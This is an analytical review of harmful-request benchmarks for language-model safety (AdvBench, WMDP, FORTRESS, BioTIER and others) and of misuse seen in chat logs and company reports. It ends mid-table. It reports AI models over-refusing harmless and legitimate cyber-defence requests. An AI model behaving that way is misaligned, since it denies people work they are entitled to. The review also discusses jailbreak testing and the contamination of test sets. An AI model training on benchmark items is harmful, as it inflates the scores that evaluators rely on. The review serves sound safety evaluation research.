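*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* makes AdvBench look much less repetitive. The researchers removed duplicates from their pool of older items using the same embedding model as Golchin and Wetter and a threshold of 0.85, and 360 of AdvBench's 520 items (69%) remained. A few of the 160 lost items may not have been duplicates, because the researchers also removed five requests involving child sexual abuse from the pool.

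| What was counted | Similarity threshold | AdvBench (520 items) | HarmBench (200 standard items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items with no near neighbour, Golchin and Wetter | 0.85 | about 57 | about 168 |
| Items left after keeping one per group, Golchin and Wetter | 0.90 | 207 | 200 |
| Items left after removing duplicates, *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* | 0.85 | 360 | 200 |

Part of the gap comes from what the researchers counted. Suppose a list of ten items consists of five pairs of duplicates. The list is 0% unique if researchers count only the items that have no duplicate, but 50% of it remains if they delete one item from each pair.

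Counting can't easily explain the whole gap, though. If each of AdvBench's non-unique items had exactly one near-duplicate, deletion would leave about 290 items, not 360. More can survive if the items form chains. For example, if A resembles B and B resembles C, but A does not resemble C, all three have a near-duplicate, yet deleting B alone removes the duplication and leaves A and C.

Chains might also explain why Golchin and Wetter kept only 207 items when they removed duplicates for a later experiment. Their threshold of 0.9 treats fewer pairs as duplicates than 0.85 does, so one would expect more than 360 items to survive. If they treated each chain as one group and kept a single item from it, they would have deleted many more.

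The HarmBench figures appear inconsistent. If 16% of its items have a near neighbour at a threshold of 0.85, removing duplicates should have deleted at least some of them, but the pooled set kept all 200. Golchin and Wetter also kept all 200 at 0.9, even though they report that only 85% of the items are unique at that threshold. The two groups may have processed the text differently, or there may be a mistake somewhere. For now, it seems reasonable to assume AdvBench contains roughly 200 to 360 distinct requests, and to be unsure whether HarmBench has a duplication problem at all.

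### How one list's choices spread

According to Golchin and Wetter, more than 5,700 papers cite AdvBench, HarmBench or the main benchmarks that followed them. Many later benchmarks also contain the older items, because researchers copy, translate or rewrite existing requests to make new tests. StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench include items from AdvBench, and HarmBench's standard items are partly based on it. Because these four benchmarks overlap, a developer whose model does well on all of them might mistake the results for those of four independent tests.

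Reusing items saves work, keeps results comparable and avoids writing new dangerous material. It can also produce new findings. Dahir took 50 items from HarmBench and 50 from AdvBench and paired each with a Somali translation. Four small open models refused 83% to 100% of the English requests but only 5% to 60% of the Somali ones. Most of the Somali answers that were not refusals were incoherent, off-topic or in the wrong language, so the models did not necessarily give harmful help. Still, the reused items showed that refusals don't carry over reliably from English to Somali.

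The benchmark could not test how the models handle harms particular to Somali speakers, because every request came from an English list. AdvBench has no categories, so Dahir also had to sort its items by keyword and then check the results by hand. Despite the new language and categories, the benchmark still reflects choices that two groups of researchers made in 2023 and 2024.

When benchmarks reuse each other's requests, they also reproduce each other's gaps. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* adds 30 handwritten requests about privacy and self-harm to its pool because AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT all lacked these categories. The researchers were using AILuminate's taxonomy, which includes both. If they had only compared the three benchmarks with one another, they could have missed the gap because all three share it.

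### What small lists do to the results

Beyer and colleagues report that the usual datasets for jailbreaking contain only 100 to 500 harmful requests, and that researchers often use a fraction of them. They cite evaluations with 40, 50, 100 and 159 requests. One reason is the computation required, since by their count a widely used automated attack needs 256,000 passes through the model for each request.

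With so few items, chance has a large effect on the score. In an example from Beyer and colleagues, a jailbreak succeeds on 75 of 150 items. The measured success rate is 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 58%. With 50 items, the margin would be about plus or minus 14 percentage points, so a researcher could easily mistake luck for an improvement. Beyer and colleagues also calculated that key results in a 2024 paper by Guan and colleagues would have been inconclusive if they had been based only on public datasets.

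Souly and colleagues calculate that 313 items are enough to estimate a jailbreak's average score to within about 5 points, with 90% confidence, in the worst case. They consider this adequate for researchers who need to test an attack repeatedly while developing it, but not for a definitive measure of a model's robustness, so they advise developers to add larger evaluations.

Perfect scores are also less certain than they look. Two of the models Dahir tested refused all 100 English requests, but the confidence interval for their refusal rate runs from 96% to 100%. Their true failure rate on such requests could therefore be as high as 4%, which is a lot for a model with many users. Dahir's categories contain only 10 to 20 items each, and if a model refused all 10 items in a category, the same formula would give an interval from 72% to 100%. Dahir sensibly treats the category results as a rough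 indication. However, 100 items are plenty to establish the gap between languages, since one of the models refused 100% of the English requests and 7% of the Somali ones.

Duplicates make the problem worse. The usual formulas assume that items are independent, but a model that refuses one request will probably refuse a near-copy of it. With 520 independent items, the margin would be at most 3.6 points at 90% confidence. If AdvBench contains only 207 distinct requests and a model responds the same way to near-copies, the margin is about 5.7 points. Taking a random subset does not help, because it may still include several versions of the same request.

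Adding more stock examples to a list would reduce the statistical error but not the error from choosing unrepresentative harms. The confidence interval covers only how a model would do on more requests like those in the list, and Beyer and colleagues point out that real-world requests may not resemble them.

### The case for obvious requests

Zou and colleagues wanted AdvBench to contain requests that most safety-trained models would already refuse if asked directly. They said they did not want to start a debate about what models should be allowed to produce, and they did not present the requests as a sample of real misuse. The models they tested mostly did refuse. When they sent 388 of the requests without any attack, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 complied with none, GPT-3.5 with 1.8% and GPT-4 with 8%.

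A more general defense of explicit requests is that they serve as a deliberate minimum test. A model that helps with an openly criminal request has no working safeguard against that request, and nobody can excuse the failure by saying the user might have had a good reason. The test takes little enough effort to repeat after every change to a model, and a bad result is alarming even if the list of requests has many flaws. Unambiguous requests also make it easier to compare companies that set different limits on what their models will help with.

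This is a convincing defence of the blunt wording if people treat the test as a minimum. Failing it is strong evidence of a problem, but passing it is only weak evidence of safety. The defence doesn't justify AdvBench's repetition or its choice of harms. Two dozen requests about bombs are hardly a more thorough minimum than two or three, and an equally explicit list could include one request for each of several hundred different harms.

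Zou and colleagues also expected that AdvBench might need adjusting as developers changed what their models prohibit. Three years later, Dahir still drew half of a new benchmark from it.

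## How weapons and other high-consequence domains are tested

A high-consequence domain is a field in which a single successful attempt could harm very many people, such as biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure. Most general benchmarks have a category for such weapons, but the people who supply its examples are usually not specialists.

BELLS-O, the test for moderation filters, is a typical case. Of its 100 CBRN requests, Waibl and colleagues wrote 30, took 40 from older datasets and had an uncensored language model generate the other 30. They also built a set of harmful answers to test filters that screen a model's output, but they did not check whether the answers were factually correct, because this was outside their expertise. That is defensible for testing a filter, which should block dangerous-looking instructions whether or not they would work, but it lets a filter do well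 just by recognising the subject.

Cost is part of the reason for such shortcuts. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that its 4,157 expert-written questions cost over $200,000 to develop, or nearly $50 each. AdvBench cost almost nothing because a language model wrote it. Realistic requests may also be dangerous even without answers, since an expert's question can show a reader which step is difficult or which approach is worth trying. Grading the answers for accuracy also takes a specialist.

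A label such as "chemical and biological" therefore shows only that the benchmark's makers considered the subject. Every request under it could be for facts found in any encyclopedia. A model could refuse them all and still help with the few steps where most would-be attackers fail.

### Multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, by Li and colleagues, tests knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security without asking for dangerous help. Academics and technical consultants first worked out how an attacker might proceed in each field, then wrote questions the attacker would need to be able to answer. Each question covers knowledge that is a precursor to, a component of, or closely related to the hazardous knowledge.

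At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. The researchers dropped any question that a specialist flagged as sensitive, had two more experts examine each biology and chemistry question, and took legal advice on export controls.

The score is the share of four-option questions that a model answers correctly, so guessing gives 25%. It does not measure refusal, since a model that knows every answer might still decline to help an attacker. Li and colleagues wanted the score mainly for research on unlearning, or training a model to forget a subject. Their unlearning method cut one model's biology score from 76.3% to 30.9%, while its score on a general-knowledge test fell only from 72.9% to 69.0%. In a smaller model, the method also removed harmless introductory knowledge of virology and computer security.

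Li and colleagues had withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive, and they used these to check whether the public questions were a fair stand-in. Two models scored similarly on the withheld and public questions, both before and after unlearning. This is encouraging, but only two models were tested, and the same group wrote both sets. Li and colleagues think a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but one with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan.

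Later testing found a weakness in the benchmark's biology questions. The current version has 3,668 questions, according to *ICCU* (2026), a paper on unlearning, and 1,273 of them are about biology. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) gave three models only the answer options for the biology questions. All three models chose correctly for 405 of them, or 32%. If the models had guessed independently, this would have happened about 20 times, so the options must often give the answer away.

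Scores are also high now. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) reports biology scores of about 86% for two models that anyone can download. A score that high does little to show which of two strong models is more dangerous, but the test can still show whether unlearning has worked.

Developers still use it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes the 408 chemistry questions but warns that the score does not establish whether the model would give hazardous help in a conversation or could apply its knowledge to a multi-step task. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, similarly cautions that accuracy on written biology tests may not predict performance in a laboratory, which trials with novices measure more directly.

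### Requests with no innocent use

In *ClearHarm*, Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, went back to testing refusals. They objected that earlier lists included requests on which developers can reasonably differ, such as those for medical advice or extreme political opinions, and dual-use requests, where a person with a legitimate purpose might want much the same information. A jailbreak that gets an answer to either kind of request has not necessarily produced anything dangerous.

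ClearHarm contains only "single-use" requests, which have only an offensive purpose and which a model should refuse in any context. Its 179 requests cover five categories: biological, chemical, nuclear, conventional and cyber weapons. The researchers describe the focus as CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), although none of the five categories is specifically radiological.

The researchers do not mention a weapons specialist when describing how they made the list. They asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to propose categories of requests that models should refuse, picked five, and had the same model write the examples. They told it to avoid dual-use information and to use the same mix of grammatical forms in each category, so that differences in wording would not distort comparisons between categories. A model trained to avoid dangerous detail seems unlikely to write requests that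 would impress an expert.

Hollinsworth and colleagues found that many jailbreaks that seem very effective on existing lists of harmful requests were much less useful for extracting information about weapons. They gave no figures when they announced this. If the finding holds, success rates on general lists exaggerate how easily an attacker could get help with weapons. The most likely explanation is that developers train models hardest against overt requests about weapons, and ClearHarm contains only overt requests. ClearHarm is a useful minimum test for this domain, but it deliberately leaves out ambiguous requests.

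### Harmful requests with harmless counterparts

By contrast, experienced human red teamers, who probe systems for weaknesses, wrote each request in *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) at the data company Scale AI, and a second expert reviewed it. The public set has 500 harmful requests in three domains drawn from US law and international treaties. Every request uses some form of manipulation, so FORTRESS measures how well safeguards resist attack rather than whether a model declines a plain request.

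The CBRNE domain, where the E stands for explosives, has 180 of the 500 requests. By the researchers' count, 65 concern explosives, 47 radiological and nuclear weapons, 37 chemical weapons and 30 biological weapons. Biological weapons, which people probably associate most with catastrophe, thus account for 6% of a benchmark about national security. Most models did particularly badly on those 30 requests, but a sample that small gives only a rough result. Knight and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark covers narrow areas thinly and that their red teamers lack the deep specialist knowledge of actual malicious actors.

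Each request has its own rubric of four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether an answer contains particular kinds of help beyond what is easily available elsewhere. Three judge models vote on each question, and the answer's risk score is the share of questions that get a majority "yes". For example, if two of five questions got a majority "yes", the answer would score 40 out of 100. The model's overall score is the average across all requests.

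With this method, experts contribute to the rubric once and aren't needed again for each new model. The judges agreed with human graders 89% of the time. However, the rubric can only cover what its writers knew to be important. It also weights every question equally, so an answer with the one crucial detail can score lower than an answer with several minor ones.

Each harmful request has a harmless counterpart on a similar subject, which the researchers used to measure over-refusal. Across 26 models, the average risk score was 42. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest, at 14, but it refused 21.8% of the harmless requests. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest, at 78, and refused 0.6%. OpenAI's o1 had a risk score of 22 and refused only 5.2%, so a model can be fairly cautious and still refuse far fewer harmless requests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. A follow-up, *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), uses 1,235 such pairs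 to compare results in English and Korean and in American and Korean settings.

### Biology sorted by level of risk

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) is the only one of these benchmarks for which specialists in the relevant science wrote requests that a model should refuse. Fifteen experts with PhDs in fields such as virology, microbiology and biosecurity wrote 542 requests. Every request went through three rounds of expert review and needed unanimous approval. The researchers, mostly from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, then used language models to look for gaps in coverage, and the experts wrote more requests to fill them.

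They sorted the requests by how much damage the information could do:

- 249 concern knowledge that could contribute to a catastrophe, which models should withhold from all general users.
- 149 concern dual-use research, which models should refuse to the public but could discuss with verified scientists.
- 144 are harmless, and many of these are deliberately close to the boundary.

The experts varied the length, tone and technical level of the requests so that a model could not succeed by reacting to alarming words. This addresses the overt cues that Golchin and Wetter found throughout AdvBench and HarmBench.

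Marshall and colleagues put each request to 52 models ten times. Three judge models decided by majority vote whether each answer contained the substance of what the user had asked for. The models refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of the 398 requests they should have refused. Most models answered over 98% of the harmless requests, though some of the most cautious ones answered considerably fewer.

Four Claude models refused more than 94% of the 398 biology requests, but a single theme accounted for 42–45% of their failures, and they answered up to 83% of the requests on that theme. Most of the 52 models answered every request on it. Marshall and colleagues have not disclosed the theme. This is about the best evidence available that a category label can mislead, since a model can refuse 95% of expert-written biology requests and still have almost no safeguards on one subject. A general benchmark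 with a few dozen biology requests would probably have missed this gap.

BioTIER measures whether models refuse requests, not whether their answers would help anyone. Its headline figure also reflects a policy judgement, because dual-use requests make up 37% of those that models are meant to refuse. A developer who thinks the public should have that information will lose points for each one. Several AI firms helped fund the benchmark, but Marshall and colleagues state that funders had no role in its content or analysis.

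The results can also go out of date quickly. Between May and July 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro went from refusing 45.5% of requests to refusing 73.5%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 went from 67.2% to 52.3%. The requests and grading were the same both times, so the companies presumably changed their safeguards.

### Why cyber misuse is harder to test

Knight and colleagues left offensive cyber operations out of FORTRESS because they could not separate harmful requests from legitimate ones or set an objective risk threshold. Cyber defenders need to understand attacks in almost as much detail as attackers do.

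*Defensive Refusal Bias* shows how large the overlap is, using legitimate cyber-defence requests from students who were protecting live systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 30.5% of the requests that contained typical attack vocabulary and 11.2% of the rest. Their refusal rate reached 43.8% for system hardening, which means closing weaknesses before an attacker finds them. They also refused requests more often when students said they had permission (21.8% against 11.6%).

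The vocabulary may not directly cause the refusals. The researchers call the two groups of requests equivalent in meaning, but they sorted them by keyword, so the requests with attack vocabulary may also have involved more sensitive tasks. Their own analysis supports this. A classifier that used only attack vocabulary and statements of permission predicted refusals barely better than chance, while one that used the meaning of the whole request predicted them well. Either way, a benchmark that labelled similar requests harmful would reward models for refusing to help defenders.

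Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, argue that nobody can reliably infer a user's intent from a request. They found that three leading models refused one request and complied with another for identical actions, purely because the opening was different. Linder and colleagues, most of whom work at the security company Irregular, propose judging the technical content instead. Experts rate each request on five dimensions:

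- how much of an attack the answer would carry out
- how much harm that attack could do
- how much technical skill the answer demonstrates
- how much the answer would help a defender
- how often legitimate users make such requests

The ratings are expert judgments, not measurements, and Linder and colleagues leave each organisation to decide how much risk to accept. But a benchmark maker who used the ratings would have to record the benefit of each answer as well as its danger, and most harmful-request benchmarks have no way to record benefits.

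### Public and private test sets

Benchmark makers in these domains have to decide who may see the requests. If the set is public, anyone can check it. Outside researchers found that they could answer a third of WMDP's biology questions from the options alone. They could hardly have found this if Li and colleagues had kept the questions secret. But public requests can end up in a model's training data, deliberately or by accident, and inflate its score. They might also give a malicious reader ideas.

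A private set avoids these problems, but outsiders have to trust its makers. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) cites a developer's in-house test of 33 questions about biological weapons. The developer described the test so briefly that readers could hardly interpret the score. The paper suggests that publishing even one example, with details removed if necessary, would help outsiders understand the test much better while keeping most of the benefits of secrecy.

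Most recent benchmarks are somewhere in between:

| Benchmark | What outsiders can see | What the makers hold back |
|---|---|---|
| ClearHarm | All 179 requests | Nothing |
| WMDP | 3,668 questions | 122 sensitive biology questions |
| FORTRESS | 500 harmful requests and their counterparts | About 510 more harmful requests |
| BioTIER | A few examples, and the benchmark on request for legitimate testing | A separate set for detecting leaks |

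Two other biology benchmarks are more restrictive. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) publishes two of its 107 tests and keeps the full set under restricted access. The public version of *BioDisclose* (2026) will describe all 24 scenarios but replace sensitive details with placeholders. Outsiders will be able to examine its structure and grading rules, but not judge whether the original requests were realistic. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can carry out biological tasks, lists limiting dangerous information as a design principle. It also recommends having a program check the agent's work where possible, which would reduce the need for expert graders.

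Withheld items also help detect models that have trained on the public ones. Scale AI's *Fortress* leaderboard covers the public and private requests together. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a risk score of 13.0 there, compared with 14.1 on the public set alone, and DeepSeek-R1 has 74.4, compared with 78.1. Both models came out before the benchmark, so they can't have trained on it, and their lower combined scores suggest the private requests are slightly easier. A later model that did clearly better on the public requests than on the private ones may have trained on the public set.

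MLCommons applies the same caution to publishing results. For *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, it treated every disclosure as irreversible and judged it by the worst realistic harm, not the typical harm. It considered, among other things, whether a lack of information holds attackers back. This is more true of weapons of mass destruction than of most crimes, and MLCommons expects to publish results for that category only as an average across all models. For child sexual exploitation, it plans to release results for individual models once it can attach reliable margins of error, because child-safety experts said these would help organisations that respond to such abuse.

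The full records are available to authorised auditors and researchers under controlled conditions. So far, one member organisation has reviewed how MLCommons implemented the jailbreaks, which is better than no review but not fully independent.

Governments test models too. Li and colleagues noted that government institutions and major AI companies were developing evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and that the existing ones were private and covered only a few scenarios. A government institute can be more independent than a developer, but the public can't see its private tests either. The UK government also hosts Inspect Evals, an open library of tests where anyone can run the 500 public requests from *FORTRESS*.

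*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a more technical remedy, the zero-knowledge proof, which is a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. A developer could use one to prove that a particular model got the stated score on a particular test, without disclosing the model itself. Someone competent would still have to read the questions to judge whether they were any good.

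### Whether rare disasters deserve most of the effort

Knight and colleagues argue that threats to national security may attract too little investment because they are unlikely, even though their impact would be greater. Linder and colleagues argue similarly about computer security, where a small fraction of attacks causes a disproportionate share of the damage. Both arguments support choosing benchmark items by expected damage rather than by how often people attempt the misuse.

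FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) covers only CBRNE and offensive cybersecurity. One reason is urgency, since models are already very capable in both areas. The other is that developers have put the most effort into safeguards against biological weapons and cyberattacks, so if those safeguards are weak, the rest probably are too.

MLCommons objects that this scope leaves out harms that general-purpose products encounter, such as non-violent crime, hate and self-harm. It argues that a benchmark meant to guide purchases, releases or regulation should explain why it includes or excludes each harm and state what remains uncovered. MLCommons does not establish that work on weapons has taken resources away from common harms, and it offers no figures on this. Still, developers can easily put off work on a harm that no published score covers.

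FAR.AI reasonably infers that if a model's strong safeguards fail, its weaker ones will too, but good results on the strong safeguards don't show that the weaker ones work. A developer could fix every failure on the leaderboard and still have a model that writes convincing scams. Even within biology, the models with the highest refusal rates on BioTIER had almost no protection on one theme, so there is little reason to expect good results on weapons to carry over to fraud or self-harm.

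Tests for rare disasters and tests for common harms also need somewhat different people. A virologist's time is scarce and would add little to a test about fraud, while people without scientific training can write good requests about many everyday harms. It makes sense for specialists to work mostly on rare disasters, because nobody else can write or check those requests. But this doesn't justify leaving common harms out of a score that buyers will treat as a judgment of the whole model.

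## Whether the requests resemble the misuse people attempt

Chat logs, AI companies' reports about the accounts they ban, and databases of AI incidents all record some attempts at misuse. None is a fair sample, but their biases differ, so a harm that is prominent in several of them is probably common.

### Real requests are easier to act on

Chat logs allow the most direct comparison because, like benchmarks, they consist of requests. Chen and colleagues used a set of moderation filters to find the unsafe requests in two large collections of chatbot conversations, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. A language model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, then rated how hard it would be to carry out the harm in each of these requests and in each request from four benchmarks. The ratings run from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very difficult) and take legal as well as practical obstacles into account. People checked a sample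 of the ratings.

The unsafe requests had an average cost of 1.35 in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 1.13 in WildChat. The benchmark averages were 1.5 for SORRY-Bench, 1.6 for StrongREJECT, and 2.1 for both AdvBench and a set of 100 HarmBench items. The average across the benchmarks was about 1.47 times the average across the two chat logs.

That ratio shouldn't be taken too literally, because the levels are ranks and nobody has shown that a harm at level 2 takes twice the effort of one at level 1. Subtracting the minimum level of 1 from both averages raises the ratio to more than three. SORRY-Bench and StrongREJECT are fairly close to LMSYS-Chat-1M, so most of the gap comes from AdvBench and HarmBench. Those two lists seem to contain more hard-to-execute harms than ordinary unsafe chat, but it is difficult to say how many more.

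The same model rated severity from 1 to 5, where 5 means catastrophic harm, on a scale that Chen and colleagues adapted from Anthropic's safety policy. The four benchmarks had average severities between 2.2 and 2.4, with little spread around each average. They therefore differ mainly in how hard the harms are to carry out, and very few of their items can be at level 5.

Chen and colleagues argue that testing models on costly, infrequent threats creates an "illusion of safety". Their argument depends on models handling low-cost and high-cost harms differently, so they tested an open gpt-oss model on SORRY-Bench and grouped the results by cost and severity. Among requests rated severity 3, the model helped with 6.9% of those rated cost 1, 1.1% of those rated cost 2 and none of those rated cost 5.

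A benchmark's mix of requests can therefore change a model's score. With these figures, the same model would have a failure rate of 4.0% on a list split evenly between costs 1 and 2, and 6.3% on a list with nine requests at cost 1 for every one at cost 2, which is closer to the mix in the logs.

The pattern is less clear for the requests that the rater considered least severe, where the failure rate varied between 51% and 92% with no steady relation to cost. The results also include a cost level of 0, at which the model helped with 34.4% of the severity 3 requests. Chen and colleagues' written definition of the scale starts at 1, so it is unclear what the requests at level 0 have in common. They may ask for text that is harmful in itself, such as an insult, which leaves the user nothing to carry out.

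Chen and colleagues multiply a harm's severity by the probability that the user can carry it out after reading the answer, and they call the result expected harm. Suppose a user has a 50% chance of carrying out a harm of severity 1 and a 0.1% chance of carrying out one of severity 5. The expected harm is 0.5 for the mild request and 0.005 for the catastrophic one, so the mild request scores a hundred times higher.

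This conclusion depends almost entirely on the severity scale, which counts a catastrophe as only five times as bad as the mildest harm. If the catastrophe did a million times the damage, the expected harm of the catastrophic request would be 2,000 times that of the mild one. Chen and colleagues are right that benchmark designers should consider whether anyone could act on an answer, but a five-point scale isn't enough to decide how much attention catastrophes deserve.

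### What is missing from chat logs

The comparison relies on models' judgements at every stage. Moderation filters flagged the unsafe requests in the logs, and they probably detect obscene requests more reliably than polite questions from fraudsters. If so, the flagged requests make real misuse look cruder and lower in cost than it is. The model that rated cost and severity belongs to the same family as the model under test, so both could miss the same things.

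A large share of unsafe chat is sexual, as Yu and colleagues' figures for WildChat showed. Chen and colleagues likewise give sexual violence as an example of the harms that take little effort and that people request most often.

One very common category can pull down the overall average. Suppose 80% of WildChat's unsafe requests were sexual and each had a cost of 1. The other 20% would then need an average cost of 1.65 to produce the overall figure of 1.13, and 1.65 is about the average for StrongREJECT. A benchmark could therefore resemble non-sexual misuse quite well and still appear to have too high an average cost in this comparison.

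Logs of a few million conversations can miss requests that are rare but dangerous. If one conversation in ten million were a serious attempt to get help with a biological weapon, a log of five million would probably contain none, while a service that handled ten billion conversations a year would receive about a thousand. Even if the logs show that such requests are rare, a large service could still receive too many to ignore.

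People planning a crime have good reason to avoid a free research chatbot that records what they type. Chat logs also leave out the coding tools and automated agents that people now use for much of their work with AI, including some crimes.

### What companies find when they ban accounts

AI companies can examine everything an account has done, which gives them a much better view of organised misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its seven subjects are cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and illicit distillation (secretly training another model on Claude's answers).

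OpenAI has published a series of shorter reports. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), from February, includes a fake dating agency that targeted young men in Indonesia and a content farm linked to Russia. *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a group in Cambodia that ran investment, romance and gambling scams and impersonated law enforcement. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that promoted a self-described community of experts. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October, covers a Russian front organisation and an Iranian network of fake journalists.

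Fraud, influence campaigns and intrusion into computer systems dominate these published cases. Benchmarks already contain many requests about fraud and intrusion, so their examples in those areas correspond to real misuse. They cover covert influence less well. AILuminate, for example, includes elections only as a subject of specialised advice, a category that fits poorly with requests to create a network of fake news sites.

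The larger mismatch is in what people ask for. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI found that the Russian operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports for an unknown superior, and in most cases did not see them use it to create campaign material. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes another influence campaign whose members wanted help automating logins, extracting usernames and formatting data for spreadsheets. Bîzgă (2026), in *OpenAI shuts down ChatGPT accounts used by organized scam networks*, reports that the Cambodian scammers used ChatGPT to translate conversations, write promotional text and help with internal administration.

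Anthropic found that a Russian-run radio operation in the Central African Republic used Claude for employment contracts, job descriptions and staff evaluations, as well as for news stories with pro-Russian talking points. Claude refused the most aggressive request, which was to name real people as militants so that the authorities would act against them. The refusal was important, and a benchmark with a similar request would have counted it as a success, but it may have changed little because the operation still got help with most of its daily work.

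Computer intrusion is a partial exception, because many of the requests are openly suspicious. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched their activities to a standard catalogue of attack techniques. Of these accounts, 560 (67%) used Claude to develop malware, and about 65% used it to disguise files or code. A benchmark item that asks for malware is therefore a reasonable imitation of what most of these people wanted.

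Short written requests resemble what most attackers wanted more closely than what the most dangerous ones wanted, because they can represent preparing tools much more easily than an intrusion. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used Claude for lateral movement, which means spreading from one compromised machine to others on the same network. Their average risk score was 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Guru and colleagues designed this score themselves, and Claude graded part of it, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern. Most attackers used the model to prepare tools, while the riskiest also used it for hands-on work inside the victim's network.

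In biology, Anthropic considers overt malicious intent a sign that someone is not very sophisticated. None of its five biology cases involves an open request for a weapon. In one, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about adapting bird flu to mammals. The research could help scientists recognise a dangerous natural strain early, or help someone create a dangerous strain. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists in these cases intended harm, so the cases are better evidence that dual-use requests are hard to judge than that people are building weapons with Claude. They also suggest that lists like ClearHarm, which contain only requests with no innocent use, leave out the hardest decisions in this field.

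### Why published cases are not a sample

Anthropic states that its cases are the most notable and novel activity it has identified, rather than typical misuse. Guru and colleagues included only cyber accounts with enough detail to classify, which left 832. Readers therefore can't tell from either source what share of misuse is fraud or intrusion.

The companies' findings depend on what their investigators look for, and they presumably look hardest for organised groups and foreign governments. Someone who uses a chatbot once to write a threatening message to a former partner is unlikely to become a case study. Self-harm, hate and harassment are not among Anthropic's seven subjects, although each could be more common than state espionage. The companies also can't observe what people do with models they run on their own computers.

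Even with complete data, the answer would depend on whether misuse is counted by exchange or by operation. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges to a single distillation campaign by Alibaba between May and July 2026. A large network of deceptive dating apps accounted for about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Distillation would far outnumber other misuse in a count of exchanges but would be one item among many in a count of operations. Its direct harm is also mainly to the developer, and a benchmark could hardly test for it because the requests are ordinary questions about coding and reasoning.

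A large number of harmful requests may cause little damage. One advertising company used Claude to help run about 70 fake news websites, which published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Most of the articles that Anthropic identified attracted little observable engagement from real readers. A benchmark that weighted harms by the volume of attempted misuse would give this operation much more weight than one that weighted them by damage.

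### When nobody made a harmful request

Incident databases collect cases by the damage done rather than by the request, so they include misuse but also many failures in which the user asked for nothing harmful.

*RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 700 incidents from the AI Incident Database, one of the main public catalogues of real-world AI failures, and from other sources, and kept 68 conversations in which a chatbot had behaved badly. It attributed 76% of the incidents to flaws in the model, 15% to intentional abuse and 9% to technical flaws. If these percentages refer to the 68 conversations, only about ten involved abuse. Misinformation was the most common hazard, accounting for more than a third of the incidents. Misinformation usually means that a chatbot made something up, and a refusal would not have helped.

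The low share of abuse is partly a result of the selection rules. Le Jeune and colleagues included only incidents that could harm the organisation running the chatbot, and in almost 90% of these the main harm was to its reputation. When a chatbot helps someone write a scam message, the victim suffers and the organisation may never find out. The researchers also needed a published record of the conversation, and criminals seldom publish theirs.

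Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, used a broader definition of harm but restricted their study to children. They gathered 1,331 publicly reported incidents, of which 1,143 came from a monitor run by the OECD, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. They assigned each incident to the failure most directly involved:

| Main failure | Incidents | Share |
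|---|---|---|
| How an organisation deployed or governed the system | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| Model behaviour or technical failure | 196 | 15% |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% |

Of the 297 misuse incidents, 228 involved malicious use. The two annotators agreed only moderately on the type of failure, so Jiao and colleagues treat these results as provisional. However, the most difficult distinctions, such as improper versus malicious use, fall within the table's four groups, so the broad shares are probably more reliable than the finer labels.

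Three of their examples show how differently these harms arise. At a school in Spain, students used an app to create fake nude images of their classmates. The request was plainly harmful, but a benchmark for chatbots would not cover the image tool they used. In the United States, a 14-year-old died by suicide after months of conversation with a companion chatbot. At a school in the Baltimore area, without anyone making a request, a weapons-detection system mistook a bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student.

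Jiao and colleagues conclude that tests of models alone cannot anticipate the harms most often documented for children. The evidence supports this, but some of it has little to do with chatbots. Harmful-request benchmarks could not have prevented a security camera error, for example, so it would be unfair to count every such incident as a failure of those benchmarks.

The small share of misuse also calls for caution because a refused request usually causes no damage and therefore no incident. If refusals work well, misuse will make up a smaller part of the record, and someone could wrongly conclude that testing refusals was unnecessary. The databases are good evidence that a model with a perfect refusal rate could still be involved in a great deal of harm, but weak evidence about how much harm refusals prevent.

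### How the biases compare

Each record makes some harms look more common than they are and hides others:

| Record | Over-represented | Under-represented |
|---|---|---|
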